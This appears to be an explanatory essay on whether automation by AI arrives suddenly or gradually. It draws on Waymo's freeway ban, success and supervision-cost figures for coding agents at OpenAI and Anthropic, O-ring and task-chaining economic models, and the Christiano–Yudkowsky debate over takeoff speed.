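Suppose a car meets a freeway closure once every 2,000 miles and handles 99.9% of closures correctly. It will then drive into a closed section once every two million miles. If one in 20 of these errors leads to a crash, they would add one crash every 40 million miles, which would raise Waymo's rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles by only 2%. But a fleet that drove four million freeway miles a month would still enter two closed sections a month, possibly with workers standing in the road.

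The fleet's shared software makes this worse. If one car misreads a row of cones, others running the same program are likely to make the same mistake, as three did on Route 101, whereas a second human driver may well read the cones correctly. Banning every Waymo after such a mistake is therefore more reasonable than banning every human driver would be. But one successful fix could also repair the whole fleet.

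The DMV had good reason to act before anyone was hurt, because deaths might not have shown up clearly in the statistics for hundreds of millions of miles. But because of the ban, some people who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway will travel in cars driven by people, which may be more dangerous on average. Nobody outside Waymo has the freeway data to say which risk is larger.

At least the ban closed only one kind of road. The April 2026 rules had given the DMV the power to restrict a company's roads, area, hours or fleet size without taking away its permit. The earlier freeway pause suggests how much such a restriction costs:

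| 2026 | Waymo rides per week in California |
|---|---|
| April, before the pause | 330,400 |
| June | about 315,000 |
| July and August | about 288,000 |
| September, with freeways gradually reopening | about 357,000 |

Rides fell by about 13% between April and the summer low. The freeway pause may not explain the whole drop, but the service kept running without freeways. Waymo can return to them once it convinces the DMV that its cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. A further drop in the average crash rate won't be enough, because the test concerns particular situations.

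### A jump or a steep rise?

Removing the driver cuts a single car's costs abruptly. In the example, the wage bill falls from $1.67 a mile to about a cent on the day the driver gets out, even if the car drives no differently than it did the day before.

Waymo has removed the driver city by city. Holt (2026) reports in *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* that in July 2026, nearly six years after the Phoenix launch, the company was still preparing to remove the human supervisors in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. The change is abrupt in each city, but Waymo's driverless service as a whole grows in stages. Service can also expand much more slowly than permission. In August, California approved an expansion of Waymo's territory from five counties to 18, but Waymo said it would extend rides gradually.

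The mileage data fit a steep, staged rise better than a jump. Driverless mileage grew more than fourfold from 2023 to 2024 and no faster after that, so it didn't break suddenly from the earlier trend in the way that AI Impacts looks for. Someone who ignored the small numbers in 2022 might still have felt that robotaxis appeared suddenly, because 220 million miles in 18 months is much harder to miss than 1 million over two years.

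This growth required better driving, but its pace also depended on Waymo having enough cars, permits and passengers. Waymo could also lose access to a type of road in a day without its average safety getting worse. Cars with empty driver's seats have been on San Francisco's streets since 2022, but most American cities still have no driverless taxis.

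## AI agents at work: success rates and the cost of supervision

A safety driver has to watch the road for the whole trip, but someone who gives an AI agent a four-hour task can do other work and then spend half an hour checking the result. Agents can therefore be worth using even when they fail often. Some of the best evidence on how often they fail at real work comes from OpenAI, which tracks the results when its researchers delegate tasks to coding agents.

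### OpenAI's success rates

A November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents complete such tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These gains don't require a sudden improvement. Halving the error rate per step would, by the square-root rule, raise success rates from 23% to 48% and from 13% to 36%, very close to what OpenAI found over seven months.

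Success varied more between kinds of work than between these two lengths. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users).

The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that, for its earlier estimates, the company used an AI classifier to judge whether each task succeeded and grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need. OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish, which could greatly affect the success rate. Suppose 40 tasks in 100 have no clear outcome and agents succeed at 46% of the other 60, or about 28 tasks. The true success rate could then be anywhere from 28%, if all the unclear tasks failed, to 68%, if they all succeeded. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison.

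OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on inference tasks. If researchers at first delegate only inference tasks, and later delegate a mix of 39% monitoring and 61% inference tasks, the overall success rate rises from 25% to 46% even though the agents are no better.

As agents improve, researchers may give them harder tasks, which lowers the success rate and can also hide progress. According to the September report, researchers were delegating more high-level and longer work. Grouping tasks by length corrects for only part of this change, so the doubling could overstate or understate how much the agents improved.

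### Naam's critique of the benchmarks

OpenAI's October figures look poor compared with METR's horizons, which had reached about 12 hours at 50% success by February. Naam argues that the benchmarks are misleading, and compares companies' internal data with projections based on ECI, a composite index of many benchmark scores. At 80% success, the projected horizons for matching models are 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. The projection for the strongest models available on 1 September is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google.

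Agents could complete almost half of all two-to-four-hour tasks but have an 80% horizon of 12 minutes because success falls slowly with task length in OpenAI's data. Doubling the length lowers success from 46% to 35%, whereas a constant risk of failure per minute would lower it to 21%. Tasks therefore have to be much shorter before agents succeed 80% of the time. A Weibull curve through the two October figures, using the middle of each time band, gives a 50% horizon of about two hours and an 80% horizon of about ten minutes. The kind of curve METR uses gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

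Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than projected between June and October. Growth appears faster over the longer period from March to October. A Weibull curve through the March figures gives horizons of 35 minutes and three minutes, so both grew three- or fourfold in seven months, about as fast as METR's recent trend. These estimates are rough because the curve is fitted to only two points, and changes in delegation also affect them.

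One of Naam's three objections to the comparison is that ECI may not be the ideal measure. Converting an index into hours is risky at this range, because in May METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. A small error in the slope of the conversion could make a projected horizon several times too long or too short.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. If its models are the strongest, comparing them with what agents achieve inside OpenAI and Google exaggerates the gap between benchmarks and real work. This could help explain the 133-fold and 177-fold gaps, but not the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, which compare matching models.

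The remaining objection is that some real tasks are impossible, such as when a file is missing or the researcher's idea doesn't work. Suppose 15% of tasks of every length are impossible. To succeed at 80% overall, an agent must then complete 94% of the possible ones. On a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, the 94% horizon is about nine times shorter than the 80% horizon. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon. Impossible tasks could therefore account for much of a 33-fold gap, but we would need data on how common they are to know whether they do.

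Different ways of estimating human time may also contribute. Because METR times newcomers to a project, a task that counts as two hours at OpenAI might count as more on METR's scale.

Google's conclusions fit the view that agents still need a lot of help. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and found that humans remained involved even as agents took over some parts of it. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that Google lists Argon as below its critical capability levels for both automating and accelerating AI research.

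### When to delegate a four-hour task

A short 80% horizon doesn't make an agent useless, because checking can make a much lower success rate worthwhile. Suppose a task takes a researcher four hours by hand. Reviewing an agent's version takes 30 minutes, and if it is bad, the researcher does the whole task by hand. At 46% success, with a review that catches every bad result, the average time is

30 + 0.54 × 240 = 160 minutes,

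which saves 80 minutes. The break-even accuracy is 30/240, or 12.5%. Agents were already at about that level in March, even on the longer tasks.

Now suppose the researcher misses one bad result in five during review, and each missed error takes up two working days, or 960 minutes, including the time to redo the task. A bad result then takes up 0.8 × 240 + 0.2 × 960 = 384 minutes on average. Delegating at 46% success takes 30 + 0.54 × 384 = 237 minutes, so it saves only three minutes. If the researcher skipped the review, every error would take up two days, and delegating would take 518 minutes on average.

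| Success rate | Review catches every error | Review misses one in five | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 215 minutes | 326 minutes | 739 minutes |
| 46% | 160 | 237 | 518 |
| 75% | 90 | 126 | 240 |
| 90% | 54 | 68 | 96 |
| 95% | 42 | 49 | 48 |
| 99% | 32 | 34 | 10 |

With the imperfect review, delegating starts to save time at about 45% success. The rise from 23% to 46% would therefore reverse the decision, turning a loss of 86 minutes per task into a gain of three. The best choice doesn't change again until about 95%, when skipping the review becomes faster overall. In between, each percentage point of success saves just under four minutes per task.

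Improving the review can save as much time as improving the agent. When the agent succeeds 46% of the time, halving the share of errors that the review misses saves another 39 minutes. With the original review, the agent's success rate would have to rise to 56% to save as much.

Averaging success rates over all tasks can also lead to bad decisions. If the success rates for monitoring and inference code applied to four-hour tasks, delegating with the imperfect review would take 111 minutes for monitoring and 318 minutes for inference code. A firm that knew only the average might delegate both, or neither, when it should delegate only the monitoring.

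People can often rescue a failed attempt, which the example treats as worthless. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. If an agent succeeds 46% of the time and 20 minutes of guidance would rescue half of its failures, the average time with a perfect review falls from 160 minutes to 106.

An agent's success rate varies with how well its user understands the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026, using a model to rate each user's understanding. Novices achieved verified success, meaning success backed by hard evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that ran into trouble,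 the rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. The same agent could therefore be worth supervising for one user but not for another.

These rates are low partly because the standard is strict. Under a looser standard that also counts partial successes and accepts weaker evidence, novices succeeded 77% of the time, and intermediate and more expert users 91–92%. Anthropic couldn't see whether users kept the code.

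An agent's price also raises the threshold. If the researcher's time costs $100 an hour, the 80 minutes saved at 46% success are worth $133, so an agent that costs more than that per attempt isn't worth using. This constrains heavy users. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, and the 90th-percentile researcher used $23,000 worth.

As the agents' success rate rises, the researcher's output grows more steeply than the time saved. Working by hand, the researcher finishes two four-hour tasks in an eight-hour day. With perfect review, delegating raises this to three a day at 46% success, about five at 75%, nine at 90% and 15 at 99%. The maximum is 16, because each review takes half an hour. Each percentage point of success adds more output when the rate is already high, provided there are enough tasks to delegate and agents can work on several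 at once.

### Did use jump in late 2025?

Zero Shot Press' *The November Revolution* argues that coding agents became useful in November 2025, when the best scores on a version of the software-repair test SWE-bench rose from the low 70s to nearly 80% within weeks. This improvement removed less than a third of the remaining failures.

METR's horizons don't show a clear break that month either. If the 50% horizon had kept doubling every 131 days after GPT-5's release in August 2025, it would have reached about 6.4 hours by late November, slightly more than METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. The bigger gain came with Opus 4.6, which Cotra notes was released only two and a half months later. But the estimate of its horizon is so uncertain that even this gain may not have been a jump.

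Use of agents grew faster than the horizons, though over many months. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026, doubling about every two months. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, the proportion of projects showing agent activity more than doubled between late 2025 and June 2026, according to Anthropic. Vaughan (2026), in *Agentic Very Much*, reports that adoption was more than twice as high in newly created GitHub projects as in older ones.

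The Next Web reports that about 40% of OpenAI employees used Codex in August 2025 and nearly 98% did by June 2026. It notes that all the figures come from OpenAI, which sells Codex. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) says this way of working took off in 2026 at OpenAI and almost everywhere else.

The steepest rise at OpenAI may have come later still. The median researcher used just over $600 worth of agents a day in mid-August 2026 and $2,400 worth in October. OpenAI says such increases partly reflect more expensive models and changes in how agents work, so researchers didn't necessarily delegate four times as much. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a few people were comfortable running many agents while most used them sparingly.

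### Reliability, price and product design

Reliability probably explains part of the growth. In Anthropic's data, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in about six months, and success rates rose for software workers and everyone else. The fall in debugging is weaker evidence than it looks, because the share would fall by just as much if the number of debugging sessions stayed the same while growth in other uses raised the total by 74%.

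Product design and price changed at the same time. Codex began in April 2025 as a tool that people controlled by typing commands. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that even OpenAI's staff kept ChatGPT as their default work tool for the first few months. In 2026, OpenAI released Codex apps for Mac and Windows, opened it to users on free and cheap plans, and added features for office work. Johnston and colleagues mark these launches on their chart of user growth but don't measure how much growth each one caused.

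They argue that the models' ability alone can't explain adoption, because people with access to similar models used agents at very different rates. Among people who used ChatGPT or Codex over a 28-day period, fewer than 1% of individual users used Codex, compared with 17.3% of users at organisations and almost everyone at OpenAI. OpenAI's staff had no limits on use and could learn from colleagues who knew the tool well. But part of the difference must come from what people needed, since someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes has little reason to try a coding agent, however cheap or reliable it is.

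Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 25.6% of sampled individual Codex users had given it at least one task that a model estimated would take a person more than eight hours. The sample does not measure how many of these tasks succeeded.

Vaughan cites figures showing that 51% of developers use AI tools daily but only 29% trust the output. This makes sense if their work falls between the two thresholds in the supervision example, where an agent is good enough to use but still needs checking.

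### From finished tasks to faster progress

Even if agents finish tasks faster, projects may not speed up by as much. Suppose coding takes up half of a project's time, and delegation cuts coding time by a third, as in the example with 46% success and a perfect review. The project then takes 17% less time. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take half as long as before. Johnston and colleagues cite research in which large gains on individual tasks led to smaller gains in final output because people still had to do the later work.

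The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects such bottlenecks to prevent a sudden change. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but Narayanan says they ship software only moderately faster and that the benefit to users is still unclear. People still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks, so he predicts that even automating every well-defined task in most office jobs would not cause a sudden change.

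OpenAI's researchers seem to value agents highly, although they complain about the agents' research judgement and "AI slop". The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If output is proportional to headcount, this implies that agents make each remaining person at least 1.67 times as productive. But the choice was hypothetical, and people can misjudge how much a tool helps them.

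Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based partly on Claude's own ratings. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Because a task counts only once Claude does most of it, steady improvement could cause a sharp rise like this one by moving many tasks past that threshold within a few months.

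The rate of progress has risen by much less. The Rundown AI reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but the estimate did not come from a controlled experiment, and the gain may not extend to research with less clearly defined goals.

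## Many tasks at once: when separate thresholds add up to a jump or a smooth rise

Anthropic's research seems to have changed quickly. Whether a whole job or economy can do the same depends on how close together the thresholds of its separate tasks are.

### Tasks of different lengths

Suppose an economy contains tasks of one to 10,000 steps, with equal numbers between one and ten steps, between ten and 100, and so on. Firms hand over a task once a machine completes it 90% of the time. At an error rate of ε per step, the longest task they hand over has about 0.105/ε steps.

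| Accuracy per step | Longest usable task | Share of tasks usable |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 step | none |
| 99% | 10 steps | about a quarter |
| 99.9% | 105 steps | about half |
| 99.99% | 1,054 steps | about three quarters |
| 99.999% | 10,000 steps | all |

Each halving of the error rate doubles the longest usable task. Going from one step to 10,000 takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3, halvings, and each halving adds 7.5% of all tasks. The whole rise takes 93 months if the error rate halves every seven months, and 48 months if it halves every 3.6. On a graph against accuracy instead of time, though, three quarters of the tasks become usable only after accuracy passes 99%.

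If every task had 1,000 steps, none would be usable at 99.98% accuracy per step and all would be at 99.99%. Someone who tracked success rates would still see this coming, because the error rate must halve 4.45 times for a long task to go from 10% success to 90%. When tasks vary in length, the number of halvings needed to go from none usable to all usable is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the longest task's length to the shortest's. If tasks ranged from 500 steps to 2,000, that would be two halvings, or 14 months if each took seven.

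The rise is also steady only if we count tasks instead of work. A 10,000-step task contains as much work as a thousand ten-step tasks, so tasks of more than 5,000 steps contain half of all the steps in this economy. The share of work that machines can do therefore doubles with each halving of the error rate, and the last halving takes it from 50% to 100%.

By Anthropic's estimate, the share of its research that Claude leads rose by about 25 percentage points in six months. In this example, where the error rate halves every 3.6 months, the share of tasks past their thresholds would rise by only about 12 points in that time. For a rise of 25 points, the tasks would have to range over a factor of about 100 in length instead of 10,000, or the error rate would have to halve every 1.8 months. Because the estimate is rough, this is only weak evidence that thresholds in AI research are close together.

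### Rising tides and crashing waves

Evidence from a much wider range of jobs points to a smooth rise. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a crashing wave, in which AI goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on a narrow band of tasks, with a rising tide, in which it improves gradually on tasks of every length. For the study, people with experience in each occupation rated AI answers to text-based tasks, giving more than 60,000 ratings across 6,648 tasks and 41 models.

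Raters judged 60% of the answers good enough for a manager to accept without edits. A tenfold increase in the time a person would need for a task lowered the success rate only from 60% to about 53%. Mertens and colleagues estimate a slope four times as steep from METR's data, which would lower the rate from 60% to 34%.

Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take people an hour and a half rose from about 60% to 70%. That multiplied the odds of success by roughly 1.4 a year. At this pace, the success rate on tasks of a given length would take about 12 years to rise from 10% to 90%. Yet the length of task that models could do at a fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's trend. When success barely depends on task length, a small gain in success rate corresponds to a large increase in the length of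 task models can do, so Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates.

As with METR's tasks, performance on single tasks can change abruptly even when the average changes smoothly. But the average is what matters for an economy, so the study is good evidence against a jump in text-based work as a whole.

It is weaker evidence about agents, because every prompt contained all the information the model needed and answers could not exceed 700 words. This leaves out most work in which an agent opens files, uses other software and carries its own errors forward. The newest models tested were also from August 2025. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88–97% by 2030 if the trend continues, but newer models may not follow it.

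### When every step has to be good

Thresholds can bunch together because the value of automating one step depends on the others. Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) models production as a series of tasks in which a mistake in any one can ruin the product. The title refers to the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The model multiplies the quality of every step to get output, so it is pⁿ with p allowed to vary between steps.

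Suppose an item is worth $1,000 if all ten steps go right. A worker gets each step right 90% of the time and costs $200 per item if even one step needs a person. A machine gets each step right 99% of the time and costs $50 per step.

| Steps automated | Expected value | Machines | Wage | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $349 | $0 | $200 | $149 |
| 1 | $384 | $50 | $200 | $134 |
| 5 | $562 | $250 | $200 | $112 |
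| 9 | $822 | $450 | $200 | $172 |
| 10 | $904 | $500 | $0 | $404 |

Automating the first step raises the expected value by $35, which is less than the machine costs. Automating the tenth raises it by $82, because the other nine steps are now more likely to have gone right. It also saves the $200 wage. A firm that tried automating only one step would conclude that automation loses money, although automating all ten would nearly triple its profit.

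As the machine's accuracy improves slowly from 90%, the best choice is to automate nothing until accuracy reaches about 95.8%, and then to automate all ten steps. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, also conclude that firms may need to automate tasks in bundles even when the technology improves smoothly. The worker's job disappears at 95.8%, but profit is $149 both just before and just after the switch. Profit then rises steeply, to $237 at 97% and $404 at 99%.

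A machine is usually better at some steps than others, which spreads the change out. Suppose it reaches 99% on nine steps but lags on the tenth. The firm then keeps the worker for that step until the machine passes about 74% on it. The worker gets the step right 90% of the time, but the firm still switches to the less accurate machine because removing the last person saves the whole wage.

Until then, the worker may become more valuable. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, automating some tasks lets the worker spend more time on the rest. Suppose a worker has ten hours for two steps, and each hour spent on a step adds ten percentage points to its quality. Splitting the time evenly gives 50% × 50%, or 25%. If a machine does one step at only 40% quality, the worker can spend all ten hours on the other and bring it to 100%, which gives 40% × 100%, or 40%.

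In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas uses the model to argue that truck drivers face more risk than management consultants. A firm has far more reason to spend $10 million automating a task when it is the only one left than when 19 others still need a person. Long-haul driving consists of a few core tasks, while consulting combines at least seven or eight. A reader commenting under the article infers that workers in jobs with many tasks will become more and more valuable, then suddenly lose that value.

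The encyclopedia entry *O-Ring Theory* notes that in Kremer's model, several low-skill workers cannot replace one high-skill worker. With AI, majority voting sometimes allows a similar substitution, since several attempts by a cheap model can match one attempt by a better model. Where voting works, firms can automate a weak step earlier by spending more, and the thresholds spread out again.

### Chains of steps with one check at the end

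Another reason for firms to automate neighbouring steps together is that it reduces checking. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), a firm can let AI carry out several consecutive steps and have a person check only the last result. For example, a data scientist might let AI fetch the data, analyse it and draft the report, then check only the report.

Suppose a job has five steps that each take ten minutes by hand. Checking the AI's result takes a worker eight minutes, however many steps the AI has done. If the result is wrong, the AI repeats the whole chain and the worker checks again, so a chain of n steps takes an average of 8/pⁿ minutes of the worker's time, where p is the AI's chance of getting each step right.

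| AI accuracy per step | Cheapest arrangement | Worker's time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Everything by hand | 50 minutes |
| 65% | Two chains of two steps, one step by hand | 48 minutes |
| 70% | A chain of three and a chain of two | 40 minutes |
| 80% | One chain of five | 24 minutes |
| 90% | One chain of five | 14 minutes |

A single AI step with its own check is faster than handwork only above 80% accuracy, but a chain of two AI steps is faster above about 63%. At about 63%, the firm goes from using AI for none of its steps to using it for four out of five. The worker's time doesn't jump, because the firm switches at the accuracy where the two arrangements take equally long.

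Demirer and colleagues find signs of chaining in current AI use. They combined data on which tasks people give to Anthropic's models with the order of steps in documented business processes and occupations. Steps done by AI came in unbroken runs more often than chance would produce. Similar steps were also more likely to go to AI when the neighbouring steps did too, which makes it less likely that the runs only reflect the kind of work AI does well. A language model supplied the order of steps within occupations, but the business processes, which practitioners had put in order, gave similar results. The data suggest that neighbouring steps affect each other, but they don't show firms switching abruptly over time.

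### Shared models and shared rules

Unrelated tasks may depend on the same AI model. When a company releases a better one, every customer can use it that day, as eBay's shoppers did when the site changed its translation system. In the mixed-length economy, a release that halved the error rate would make another 7.5% of tasks usable at once, and one that cut it tenfold would add 25%. Mertens and colleagues found that newer models improved success by about the same amount on short and long tasks, so releases seem to help many tasks together. They also found a rising tide over time, because each release was a small step.

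A shared weakness can cause a larger jump. Suppose agents could otherwise handle tasks of up to 100 steps but cannot get through firms' login systems. No task that requires logging in is usable, however accurate the agents become at everything else. Fixing the login problem would make half of those tasks usable on the same day, if their lengths follow the pattern in the example.

Progress can build up in the same way while a law prevents its use. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, mentions rules against automating the work of lawyers or judges as a bottleneck that it does not yet include. Suppose a law requires a person to carry out every task in some field, and machines' error rate halves every seven months while the law is in force. If the law lasts 28 months after machines would have become usable for the first task, they become usable for about 30% of tasks on the day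 it ends.

If an insurer instead covered only tasks that machines complete 99% of the time, the longest usable task would be about a tenth as long as under a 90% requirement. If the error rate halves every seven months, every task would become usable about two years later, but the thresholds would stay just as far apart. An insurer would bring them together only by approving or rejecting a model for all its uses at once.

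Data can also link tasks. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model an economy in which automated tasks produce data that helps automate others. This can make early automation uneven. Even if the economy eventually automates everything, the share of tasks left to people shrinks slowly in the long run, following a power law. For example, the share might halve each time the elapsed time doubles, falling from 20% after 10 years to 10% after 20 and 5% after 40.

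### The dispute over AI takeoff

The largest version of this question is whether AI will transform the world gradually or almost overnight. AI researchers call this transition takeoff. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2018 essay that takeoff would be gradual. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, answered the essay point by point in a 2021 exchange with Christiano.

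Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes him as expecting AI that can produce 50% annual growth to arrive years before AI that can produce 100%.

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is nearly as valuable. If an AI that could take over the world is worth a huge investment, a weaker one was probably worth half as much investment six months earlier. Humans achieved vastly more than chimpanzees with fairly similar brains, but Christiano thinks we can learn little from this, because evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, while AI developers will try to make useful systems at every stage.

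Yudkowsky replied that a slightly worse technology can be nearly worthless. The first nuclear reactor was almost critical an hour before it became critical, but an almost critical reactor produces little power. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not planes that flew 80% slower. Nobody released a cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year before Bitcoin and got 10% of its transactions. He also thought regulation would keep weaker AI from having much economic effect, so growth might stay near 5% a year until an AI became powerful enough to bypass people altogether.

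Christiano therefore has to assume that people can benefit from an AI that often fails, while Yudkowsky has to assume that partial success brings little benefit in the most important uses, or that something stops people from getting that benefit.

If the error rate halves every seven months, an AI that completes a long task 90% of the time today would have completed it 83% of the time six months ago. If the error rate halves every 3.6 months, the figure is 72%. The older version was already worth using for routine letters, where the break-even accuracy was 33%, as Christiano expects. For unchecked payments, an AI with 99% success today had about 98.2% six months ago at the slower pace, so each payment would have taken 18 minutes on average, compared with ten by hand. That version would have wasted time, as Yudkowsky expects. But a two-minute check that caught every error would have reduced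 the average to about 2.2 minutes. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether people can check an AI's work before its errors do damage.

Yudkowsky's strongest example involves feedback in a reactor, where each generation of neutrons produces the next. He compares multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001. Starting from 1,000 neutrons, a factor of 0.999 leaves practically none after 10,000 generations, while a factor of 1.001 produces about 22 million. Error-correcting codes have a similarly sharp threshold.

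Even so, someone could predict when a reactor will become critical by measuring its neutrons. With a steady outside source, the reactor produces a total of 1/(1 − k) neutrons for each one supplied, where k is the multiplication factor. That total is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Yudkowsky's point is that being able to predict the change doesn't make the reactor useful any earlier.

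They also disagree about what happens when people leave a process entirely. Christiano expects that by then people will be improving output only modestly, so their departure won't make it jump. Yudkowsky replies that this poorly describes how cars replaced horses. In the ten-step example, automating the last step raises expected output by 10%, from $822 to $904, which fits Christiano's view, though profit more than doubles.

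Speed gives a different result. Suppose machines do their share of a job 100 times faster than people. With 90% of the work automated, the whole job goes about nine times faster. Automating the last 10% makes it go 100 times faster. Christiano's view holds if firms can stop using people as soon as they slow the work too much. If the machine cannot do the last 10% at all, or a law reserves it for people, the speedup stays at about nine times until that changes, and then jumps. Christiano accepts a version of this, and told Yudkowsky that a very fast takeoff is likely if people are unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day become willing.

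Coding assistants have since provided some evidence. In 2021, Yudkowsky thought Codex, then a new code-writing model, had suddenly appeared at a surprisingly high level. Christiano considered it a good demonstration that was still not useful, and predicted a series of slightly less bad assistants that would speed up coding significantly. His prediction was closer to what happened. Five years later, OpenAI's agents complete about half of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks, and people found them useful well before that. This supports Christiano's view for work that people can check, but it is weaker evidence about an AI that acts without supervision or redesigns itself.

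Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. A continuous takeoff can also be short. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* estimates the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of economic tasks to AI that could automate all of them. It gives a 15% chance that this takes less than a year and a 60% chance that it takes less than five, without assuming any sudden break in progress.

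In the mixed-length economy, going from 20% of tasks to all of them takes about 10.6 halvings of the error rate, or 38 months if each halving takes 3.6 months. For this to happen within a year, the error rate would have to halve about every five weeks, or the remaining tasks would have to differ in length by a factor of only ten. AI that speeds up its own development could shorten the halving time. If the first halving took seven months and each one after that took 10% less time than the last, the whole rise from the shortest tasks to the longest would take about 53 months, compared with 93 at a constant seven months per halving. The thirteenth halving would take about two months.
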